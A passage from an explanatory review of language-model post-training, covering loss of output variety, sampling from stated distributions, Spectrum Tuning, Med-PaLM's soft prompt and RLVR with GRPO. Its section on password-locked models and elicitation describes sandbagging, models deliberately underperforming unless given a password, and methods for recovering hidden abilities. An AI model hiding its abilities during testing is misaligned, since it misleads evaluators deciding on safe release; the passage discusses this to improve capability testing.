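*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under such a penalty, any answer that starts with a nonzero probability keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But the remaining probability can be small. In the last row, a user would need about 100 flips for an even chance of seeing tails at least once.

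The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, so this training reduces the variety of the model's responses mainly when the example responses are less varied than the base model's.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to flip a coin, and it said heads 85% of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. They then told it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times, and B all 200 times when they swapped the percentages. GPT-4o evidently used the instruction, but only to pick the more likely answer.

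The researchers measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to produce the requested distribution, from 0 (perfect) to 1. Eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52 across five target distributions. One of these prompts named the bias and another gave a sampling procedure. When they instead asked for the probabilities, or for a list of 20 draws, the average error was 0.03. A list is easier because the model can use its earlier answers to balance the later ones, which it can't do across separate calls.

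Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more random, doesn't solve the problem. When the target was a 70/30 split, GPT-4o gave its first choice about 2.5 million times the probability of its second. Restoring that split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

To see whether tuning was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. On the fair coin, base Llama gave its more common answer 55% of the time and tuned Llama 91%. All three base models still failed on both uneven five-way targets. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised, without RLHF, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

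In the OLMo-2 family, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after direct preference optimization and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, made by pretraining the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens without instructions, had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20.

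The researchers also varied the size of the tuning update. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor $\alpha$, and added it back to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

A scaling factor of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released tuned model, and 1.25 gives a model with an exaggerated update. Every model received the same prompt, which contained three solved examples.

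| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (supervised tuning only), error | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, error | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of the top answer | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Exaggerating the update made the top answer more probable, as we would expect if the update itself concentrates probability. If the exaggeration had merely damaged the model, its answers would probably have become more erratic.

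This matters to researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it opinion questions 50 times each. It gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs. When they instead asked it once for the distribution of the public's answers, the error against real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

### Fewer mistakes and fewer ideas

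A loss of variety isn't always bad, since a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning, first for all the answers and then for the correct ones alone.

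On 15 tasks, the version trained to write out its reasoning kept 38% of the base model's variety on average, and the ordinary chat version kept 34%. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%. The reasoning version lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, which used responses from only two other models. The chat version was fine-tuned on examples from more sources, and it lost less at that stage but more in preference training.

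How much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers depended on the task. On the instruction-following test IFEval, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were compared. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for the programming benchmark HumanEval, where nearly all of the measured loss came from removing wrong programs.

An AI judge preferred both tuned versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 attempts contained the equivalent of 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9. The reasoning version's wording became more varied while its stories became more alike, so counting different words would not reveal the loss of variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also finds less variety in tuned models' stories, even when the prompt asks for a brainstorm first or for several different stories at once. In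 most of its tests, larger tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish three properties that a model needs when a request has many good answers:

- *In-context steerability* is the ability to change predictions in response to new information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones.
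- *Output coverage* is the ability to produce many different valid answers.
- *Distributional alignment* is how closely the model's probabilities match a target, such as the public's answers to a poll.

They built a collection of more than 90 tasks and compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons of steerability and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary benchmarks, where examples in the prompt only bring out an existing ability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The harm was therefore specific to tasks in which the prompt has to override the model's expectations.

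Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is supervised fine-tuning on different data. Each training text describes a task, then lists many outputs in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model trains on the outputs for one pass. Because several outputs could come next, it lowers its loss by matching its probabilities to how likely each one is, and updating those probabilities as it sees more examples.

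The table shows averages over the three model families on tasks kept out of training. Yield is the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at requests such as naming a prime number or a car model.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Yield, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Yield, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
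| Distance from target distribution (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Steerability, relative accuracy on multiple-choice tasks | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Steerability, relative loss on the same tasks (lower is better) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |

Spectrum-tuned models did better than the base models on all of these averages, by a wide margin when the prompt had only a description and by smaller margins otherwise. On these held-out steerability tasks, the instruction-tuned models chose the right answer almost as often as the others, but their loss was more than twice as high, which suggests that they were far too confident when wrong.

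Spectrum tuning doesn't combine these gains with the benefits of instruction tuning. Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41% on IFEval, while the instruction-tuned version scored 81%. Sorensen and colleagues think there may be a fundamental tension between giving the single best chat response and covering many good ones.

### Base models that outscore tuned ones in mathematics

Some researchers report that tuning also harms reasoning. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave models 20 attempts at each problem and measured pass@20. These are some of their results on GSM8K, in percent.

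| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

When given no examples, the tuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters beat the tuned Kimi K2, which has more than a thousand times as many. The test procedure is a more plausible explanation for this result than a difference in mathematical ability.

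The researchers started each of a base model's 20 attempts with a different first token, then always took the most probable next token. A small separate model extracted the answer from the output. The tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, and sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a token that is normally twice as likely as another about a million ($2^{20}$) times as likely. The tuned models therefore mostly repeated one attempt, while the base models made 20 different ones. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

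With eight examples, the larger tuned models regained about 30 points, so they had not lost the ability to do the mathematics. The results also depended on the grading program. On the harder benchmark Math-500, base Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version with one program and 0.8 points higher with another.

The study also tests medical calculations, to see whether the benefits of tuning carry over to another field. With one example in the prompt, base Kimi K2 scored 89.4% and the tuned version 74.8%. The base model led by 28 to 35 points on risk, severity and diagnosis, where many answers are small whole numbers and 20 varied attempts can easily include the right one by luck. It led by 10 points or less in the other four categories. Some of the data also look wrong, since two different 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories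 when tested without examples.

Munjal and colleagues also report that tuned models did much worse on altered versions of mathematics problems, and take this as a sign of memorization. They give no base model scores on the altered problems, so their results don't show whether tuning caused the drop.

### Filling gaps in code

Programming offers a clearer case, because many base models for code are trained on *infilling*, which means writing a missing piece between the code before and after it. Code editors use infilling to suggest code as a programmer types. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families with their tuned versions.

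After instruction tuning, the score on SAFIM, an infilling benchmark in four programming languages, fell from 69.7% to 57.4% for the largest Qwen model and from 64.3% to 11.0% for the largest DeepSeek model. But all seven tuned models did better than their base versions at completing a function from a written description. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on one such test rose from 36.1% to 63.6%.

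The researchers examined 50 failures per model on each benchmark. For the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on SAFIM, unnecessary extra code accounted for 10% of the base model's failures and 58% of the tuned model's. Combined with the overall scores, these samples suggest that the model wrote code that did the wrong thing roughly 36% of the time before tuning and 32% after. So most of the drop in score from 60.3% to 23.6%, and possibly nearly all of it, probably came from the tuned model writing more than the gap required, though some answers with extra code may also have contained other errors.

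Instruction tuning doesn't always cause such a large loss. When Chang and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on public instruction data, its average infilling score fell by only about 2% in relative terms. They used less data than commercial developers do, so the official models' larger losses may come from longer or different training.

### Whether the tests are fair to base models

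In all of these comparisons, a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer, a problem that Chan and colleagues call the *instruction-following confound*. It can hide an ability or make a model seem to have one it lacks.

They illustrate the second problem with the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". A model can reach the valid conclusion, "Sam made dinner", by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that followed it. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same procedure gives "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. Chan et al. tested 13 base models on 7,600 prompts of each kind, and most of the models usually completed both kinds this way. They didn't test tuned models, so the experiment doesn't establish that tuning replaces the copying with reasoning.

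Chan and colleagues accept that few-shot prompts could in theory make the task clear, but warn that a model may only imitate the format of the examples or how often each answer appears. They object to treating a model's errors as evidence of what it can't do, though they accept that base model scores are useful for predicting performance after tuning.

The confound is a serious problem for claims that tuning taught a model something, but it matters less when the base model does better. Even then, base models might seem more varied only because some of their answers are wrong or irrelevant. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring yield, which counts only valid answers. With three examples in the prompt, the base models still produced nearly twice as many valid answers as the tuned ones. Wrong or irrelevant answers also can't explain the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues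 found, because they found it among correct answers.

The sampling result is also well supported. Random answers alone wouldn't match a 70/30 target, and in the scaling experiment Jang and colleagues changed only the weights. A base model could still have copied proportions from the examples in its prompt, but in that case tuning made the model worse at using the same examples. The infilling losses are credible too, since infilling is the kind of task base models are trained for. The mathematics results are much weaker, mainly because the test was unfair to the tuned models.

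### Lost or harder to reach

Prompts restore only some of the missing variety. For the simulated survey, Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options between calls, which reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Karouzos and colleagues turned off the reasoning model's written reasoning, but its answers remained just as uniform on nearly every task and became less accurate. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights.

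More training can restore much more of the variety. Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been instruction-tuned. With a description and three examples, the average yield rose from 20.7 to 45.2, close to the 49.2 they got from base models. The distance from target distributions was the same for both starting points. The variety may have remained in the weights, or the new training may have taught it again. The training set, with more than 50,000 sequences on individual people alone, was too large for the result to point clearly to elicitation.

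Anyone with the base model's weights can use it for tasks that need variety. But as Sorensen and colleagues point out, many companies restrict access to their base models, so their customers have to rely on prompts or whatever further training the company allows.

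## Drawing out one ability with prompts and small-scale tuning

Targeted elicitation, the third step in making a language model, can take very little data and compute. A better prompt needs no training, and a few dozen examples can change how a model answers questions in a whole field. These methods matter for safety testing because a model that fails a test may do much better with a different prompt.

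### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the solved examples in a few-shot prompt include the steps that lead to each answer. Jason Wei, who led the research on FLAN, introduced the method with other Google researchers in 2022. The two prompts below differ only in the example answer.

| Part of the text | Ordinary few-shot prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | A library has 240 books. It lends out a quarter of them and then buys 35. How many are on its shelves? | The same |
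| Example answer | 215 | A quarter of 240 is 60, so 240 − 60 = 180 books remain. 180 + 35 = 215. The answer is 215. |
| New question | A bakery makes 18 trays of 12 rolls and has 30 rolls left at closing time. How many did it sell? | The same |
| Likely continuation | A number, which may be wrong | 18 × 12 = 216 rolls. 216 − 30 = 186. The answer is 186. |

With the ordinary prompt, the model has to produce 186 straight after the question. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has to multiply and subtract within the few tokens of the answer. With the other prompt, it can work out 216 first and then use it as part of the text from which it predicts the rest. Each step is also closer to the pretraining text than the whole problem is, since that text probably contains 18 × 12 = 216 many times but never this bakery problem.

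If *x* is the question, *a* an answer and *r* a possible chain of steps, the chance of the answer is a sum over all the chains the model might write:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

Suppose a model answers such questions correctly 20% of the time without writing steps. When it writes steps, they are correct 70% of the time, and it gives the right answer 95% of the time after correct steps and 5% after incorrect ones. Its accuracy with steps is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. Writing steps can also lower accuracy, because each step is a chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time completes all five only 59% of the time. For a question that only requires remembering a fact, it may therefore be better to answer at once.

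The examples seem mainly to get the model to write out reasoning steps it could already produce, rather than teach it how to reason. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that it matters little whether the reasoning in the examples is valid. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also work without any examples.

### Majority voting

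A chain of thought can go wrong in many ways, so a single attempt may miss the answer the model reaches most often. *Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Ten attempts would produce, on average, four votes for the right answer and two for each wrong one. The right answer usually gets the most votes even though most attempts are wrong, because the wrong votes are split among three answers. The figures in the table are for independent attempts, with ties broken at random.

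| Number of attempts | Chance that the vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 41 | About 90% |
| 101 | About 99% |

For comparison, the model's pass@11 is 99.6%. Voting does worse because it has to choose an answer without knowing which one is right.

Voting lowers accuracy on a question when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%, more attempts make the wrong answer almost certain to win. Voting therefore improves a benchmark score only if the model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is. Voting also requires answers that a program can easily compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

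### Med-PaLM and medical exams

Med-PaLM, Google's medical question-answering model, is a clear example of all three steps. Its developers started with the base model PaLM, used its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, and then trained a short prompt on answers written by clinicians. Singhal and colleagues reported results for all three models.

PaLM and Flan-PaLM were first tested on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA has questions from Indian entrance exams, and PubMedQA asks for a yes, no or maybe answer based on a research paper's abstract. The scores are percentages for the models with 540 billion parameters. All the prompts contained three to five solved examples, and each vote used 11 chains of thought.

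| Test | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | Flan-PaLM with chain of thought | Flan-PaLM with chain of thought and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| MedMCQA | 54.5 | 56.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| PubMedQA | 55.0 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 |

General instruction tuning added only 1.4 points on MedQA, or about 18 of 1,273 questions, so PaLM already had most of the knowledge that Flan-PaLM used. It added 24 points on PubMedQA. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 34.0% on PubMedQA, about the same as random guessing, while Flan-PaLM of the same size scored 67.6%. Since each PubMedQA question comes with the relevant abstract, instruction tuning probably helped the models use the abstract and choose a permitted answer rather than teaching them medicine.

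Chain-of-thought prompting alone didn't improve any of the three scores. Voting then added 7.3 points on MedQA, putting Flan-PaLM more than 17 points above the previous best model. The written reasoning could be quite good. In one question, a man with the symptoms of Parkinson's disease improves on an antiviral drug. Flan-PaLM chose amantadine, and its output included the explanation that levodopa also treats Parkinson's but isn't an antiviral, while the other three options are antivirals that don't treat it.

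In the *Nature* version of their paper, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) suggest that a medical question has many possible lines of reasoning, and that a single sample may not follow the best one. They also tried chain-of-thought examples from outside medicine, and conclude from the results that the examples prime the model for this type of problem rather than adding knowledge.

Voting lowered the PubMedQA score, which Singhal and colleagues hadn't expected. This could happen if the model often repeated the same wrong answer to a question, so that answer won the vote.

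The votes also indicate how much to trust an answer. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues took 41 samples per question and withheld the answers with the least agreement. When they withheld 45% of the answers, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%. If overall accuracy was about the same as with 11 samples, only about half of the withheld answers were right.

### A prompt made of numbers

Flan-PaLM did less well on questions that the public asks, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" These need a paragraph in reply, but much of Flan-PaLM's instruction data had very short answers. Singhal and colleagues wanted to change how the model answered without retraining it, so they trained a *soft prompt*.

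A language model converts each token of its input, normally a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. In PaLM, each list has 18,432 entries. A soft prompt consists of extra lists that training can set to any values, so they don't have to match real words. Med-PaLM's soft prompt is 100 tokens long and contains about 1.8 million numbers. Training set these numbers and left all of Flan-PaLM's weights unchanged. The soft prompt comes first in the input, followed by a written prompt with instructions or examples for that kind of question, and then the question itself.

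Five clinicians in the US and UK wrote the training examples by answering a random sample of consumer questions. They dropped any question they felt they couldn't answer well enough, which left 40 examples. Training took 200 steps of 32 examples each, so each example came up about 160 times. A clinician then ranked answers from several training runs, and the researchers chose the version that ranked highest.

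### Clinicians' ratings before and after

Nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 new questions without knowing whether Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM or another clinician had written them. Five people without medical training also rated the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers with each property.

| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
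| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Is helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

Training on forty examples brought most of Med-PaLM's ratings close to those of clinicians. In the preprint, 11.0% of Flan-PaLM's answers could have led to death or severe injury, compared with 1.7% for Med-PaLM and 1.1% for clinicians. The training examples can't have contained the medical facts needed to answer 140 other questions, so Med-PaLM must have relied mainly on knowledge Flan-PaLM already had.

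Med-PaLM still made far more mistakes than the clinicians did. About 26 of its 140 answers contained something incorrect or inappropriate, compared with 2 of theirs. According to the preprint, raters judged the content to be of great clinical significance in 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and none of the clinicians'. Flan-PaLM had incorrect or inappropriate content in 16.1% of its answers, about four fewer than Med-PaLM. That difference is within the margin of error, but the training clearly didn't fix these mistakes.

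Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM learned to give more detailed answers, which leave out less but may contain more mistakes. Longer answers may also explain some of the improvement in recall, because raters only had to find at least one correct fact. For each answer, only one person responded to each question on the rating form, and the judgements of harm were subjective.

A smaller experiment supports the view that the soft prompt improved how the model answered more than what it knew. Singhal and colleagues trained another soft prompt on multiple-choice medical questions and tested it on MedQA with chain of thought and voting. Flan-PaLM scored almost the same with this prompt (67.2%) as without it (67.6%).

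### Later medical models

Later models have far surpassed these scores. On MedQA, Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in 2023 and GPT-4 has passed 90%, according to the review *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100% in September 2026. MedQA can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models. These models also differ from PaLM in their pretraining and later training, so we can't infer from their scores how much a better prompt could have raised PaLM's.

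Newer exams give similar results. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best score was 94.8% on 839 questions. But the questions people found hard were often not the ones the models got wrong (the correlation in difficulty was only 0.40), and the models did worse on questions with images. García-Hidalgo warns against equating a model's score with a person's, and notes that the scores don't establish how well a model would do in a clinic. Med-PaLM's results were already a reason for such caution, because its exam scores and the quality of its written answers changed so differently.

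### Password-locked models

Nobody knew beforehand how much medical ability PaLM had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers knew from each model's score with the password what it could do, so they could measure how much of that performance different kinds of training recovered without the password.

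For programming, they locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that it wrote good solutions when the prompt contained the password and otherwise imitated the poor solutions of a 1-billion-parameter model. In other models, they locked the ability to solve competition mathematics problems, explain mistakes in code, or answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tuned the locked models on correct demonstrations, mostly from GPT-4, with no password in the prompt.

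On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. MMLU needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because long answers contain more information and are harder to memorize. An MMLU answer is one of four letters and conveys at most 2 bits, so a few examples give the model little information about whether it should try to answer correctly or imitate a weak model.

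The recovery also spread to problems unlike the demonstrations. Training on one category or difficulty level of mathematics problems unlocked the others just as well. In a model with both mathematics and programming locked, demonstrations of one skill helped unlock the other, even when each had its own password, though those separate locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the recovery varied by subject. The model apparently often learned something like "give correct answers" rather than "give correct answers in biology", but training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

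Elicitation failed or fell short in several cases:

- Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised performance above that of Llama 7B itself but often left it far below the hidden level, however many the researchers used.
- On explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations didn't recover the full performance, probably because the model couldn't imitate their style well.
- When the researchers had no demonstrations and only rewarded correct answers, training recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. On competition mathematics it did much worse, because the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

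The last two cases make very capable models hard to test, because if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of people, nobody can write demonstrations at its level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the problem with weak demonstrations makes the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 less reliable, since Anthropic tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

A password lock may also be unusually easy to undo because fine-tuning added it on top of an intact ability. In two of four tasks, even training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved performance. To test whether the order of training mattered, the researchers trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task before acquiring the lock, but the amount was still small.

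### Why this matters for testing models

Developers test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, before they decide whether to release a model. A success proves that the model has the ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, too few attempts or poor tools (*under-elicitation*). The model might also fail deliberately (*sandbagging*) or refuse because of its safety training. Testers therefore learn more from a failure if they have tried good prompts and some fine-tuning.

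Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it does well with the prompts it receives, and *possesses* the ability if it would do well with some reasonable prompt. The prompt mustn't supply the ability. In a test of French vocabulary, for example, the prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary. It is hard to prove that a model doesn't possess an ability, because someone may later find a prompt that works.

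Better elicitation can have a very large effect on performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected performance on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more tokens and repeated attempts, but used only one simple agent program. The paper therefore calls its results a conservative lower bound, since more elaborate methods might improve the same models' performance further.

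Since 2024, researchers have added other methods of recovering hidden abilities, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted. Fine-tuning requires correct answers and changes the model. *Activation steering* instead changes the numbers the network computes as it runs, but not its weights. An earlier benchmark found that steering failed to bring out hidden abilities, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a new version of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models.

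All of this evidence depends heavily on artificial locks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals or its reasoning about the situation. The steering paper partly answers this concern, because it found a similar lock, reversible by the same method, in models that had learned through reinforcement learning to underperform in certain contexts. However, researchers had trained those models to underperform too.

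### Opening words that bring out reasoning

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example of under-elicitation in which nobody had hidden the ability. The researchers supplied the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest. For Olmo 3 7B, a full stop with two line breaks and the word "Okay" raised the single-try score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3 14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%.

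Neither opening contains instructions to reason or guidance on how to do so. To find them, Wang and colleagues listed 20 openings for each model that it was already fairly likely to use. They sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with every opening, then picked the opening whose answers agreed most. Like majority voting, this method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, and it needs no answer key. It worked well for Olmo: the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500.

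The opening affects what kind of text follows. When Olmo's response started with "Answer", it gave a short answer. After "Okay", 97% of responses contained phrases in which the model checked its work, compared with 5% after "To". The average response also grew from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced responses that were twice as long but scored lower than those with no opening supplied. "Okay" also kept its advantage when the researchers cut off all responses at any shared limit of 1,000 tokens or more.

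Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. Olmo's mid-training data included reasoning written by other models, and 83% of these texts began with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and repeated this stage of training. With "Chicken" as the opening, the new model scored 37.2%, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% and tended to invent a problem about chicken nuggets.

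They also replaced "step by step" in the training data with "duck duck goose". "Think duck duck goose" then raised the score to 17%, about as high as "Think step by step" did. So an instruction to reason may work partly because similar words came before reasoning in the training text, not only because of what the instruction means.

The result is strong evidence that Olmo and Qwen could already solve many of these problems before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the probability of the useful openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. When the base version of Olmo continued from openings that the trained version had written, it was about as accurate as the trained version.

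Olmo may have learned much of this ability from examples of reasoning that developers added during mid-training rather than from ordinary web text, though opening with "Okay" already improved its accuracy before that stage. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama 3.1 8B, which may have had less reasoning of this kind in its training data. They also caution that longer post-training with several stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

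## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each of the model's answers, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so RLVR doesn't need a reward model. As Lambert describes, the training of the open model Tülu 3 ended with a small RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models have since used RLVR much more heavily.

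Researchers disagree about whether training teaches models new skills or elicits existing ones, and they disagree most about RLVR. The model gets no example solutions, so it learns only from its own attempts. Game-playing programs have learned new skills this way, but it is less clear whether language models do.

### GRPO step by step

A common algorithm for RLVR is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

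1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, *r*.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

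For answer *i*, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other results.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
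|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a larger effect than a common one. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so when a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Over many groups this should average out, because detours don't usually make an answer correct.

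GRPO also limits the size of each update. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token from a correct answer that started at 10% earns no further credit above 12%. For a token from a wrong answer, the pressure stops below 8%. Some versions add the KL penalty that InstructGPT used.

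### Why a group needs a correct answer

If the eight answers are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, even if some of the wrong answers were close.

The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one correct answer is the model's pass@8. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, 83% of groups contain a correct answer. At a 5% success rate, 34% do, and at one success in 10,000 attempts, about one group in 1,250 does. RLVR therefore depends on the model already being able to solve a problem some of the time. This is why reward alone worked poorly on Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models in competition mathematics.

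This dependence doesn't prove that RLVR can only elicit abilities the model already has. The set of problems a model can sometimes solve changes during training, so practice on easier problems may enable it to solve some harder ones. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment.

### Base models with many attempts

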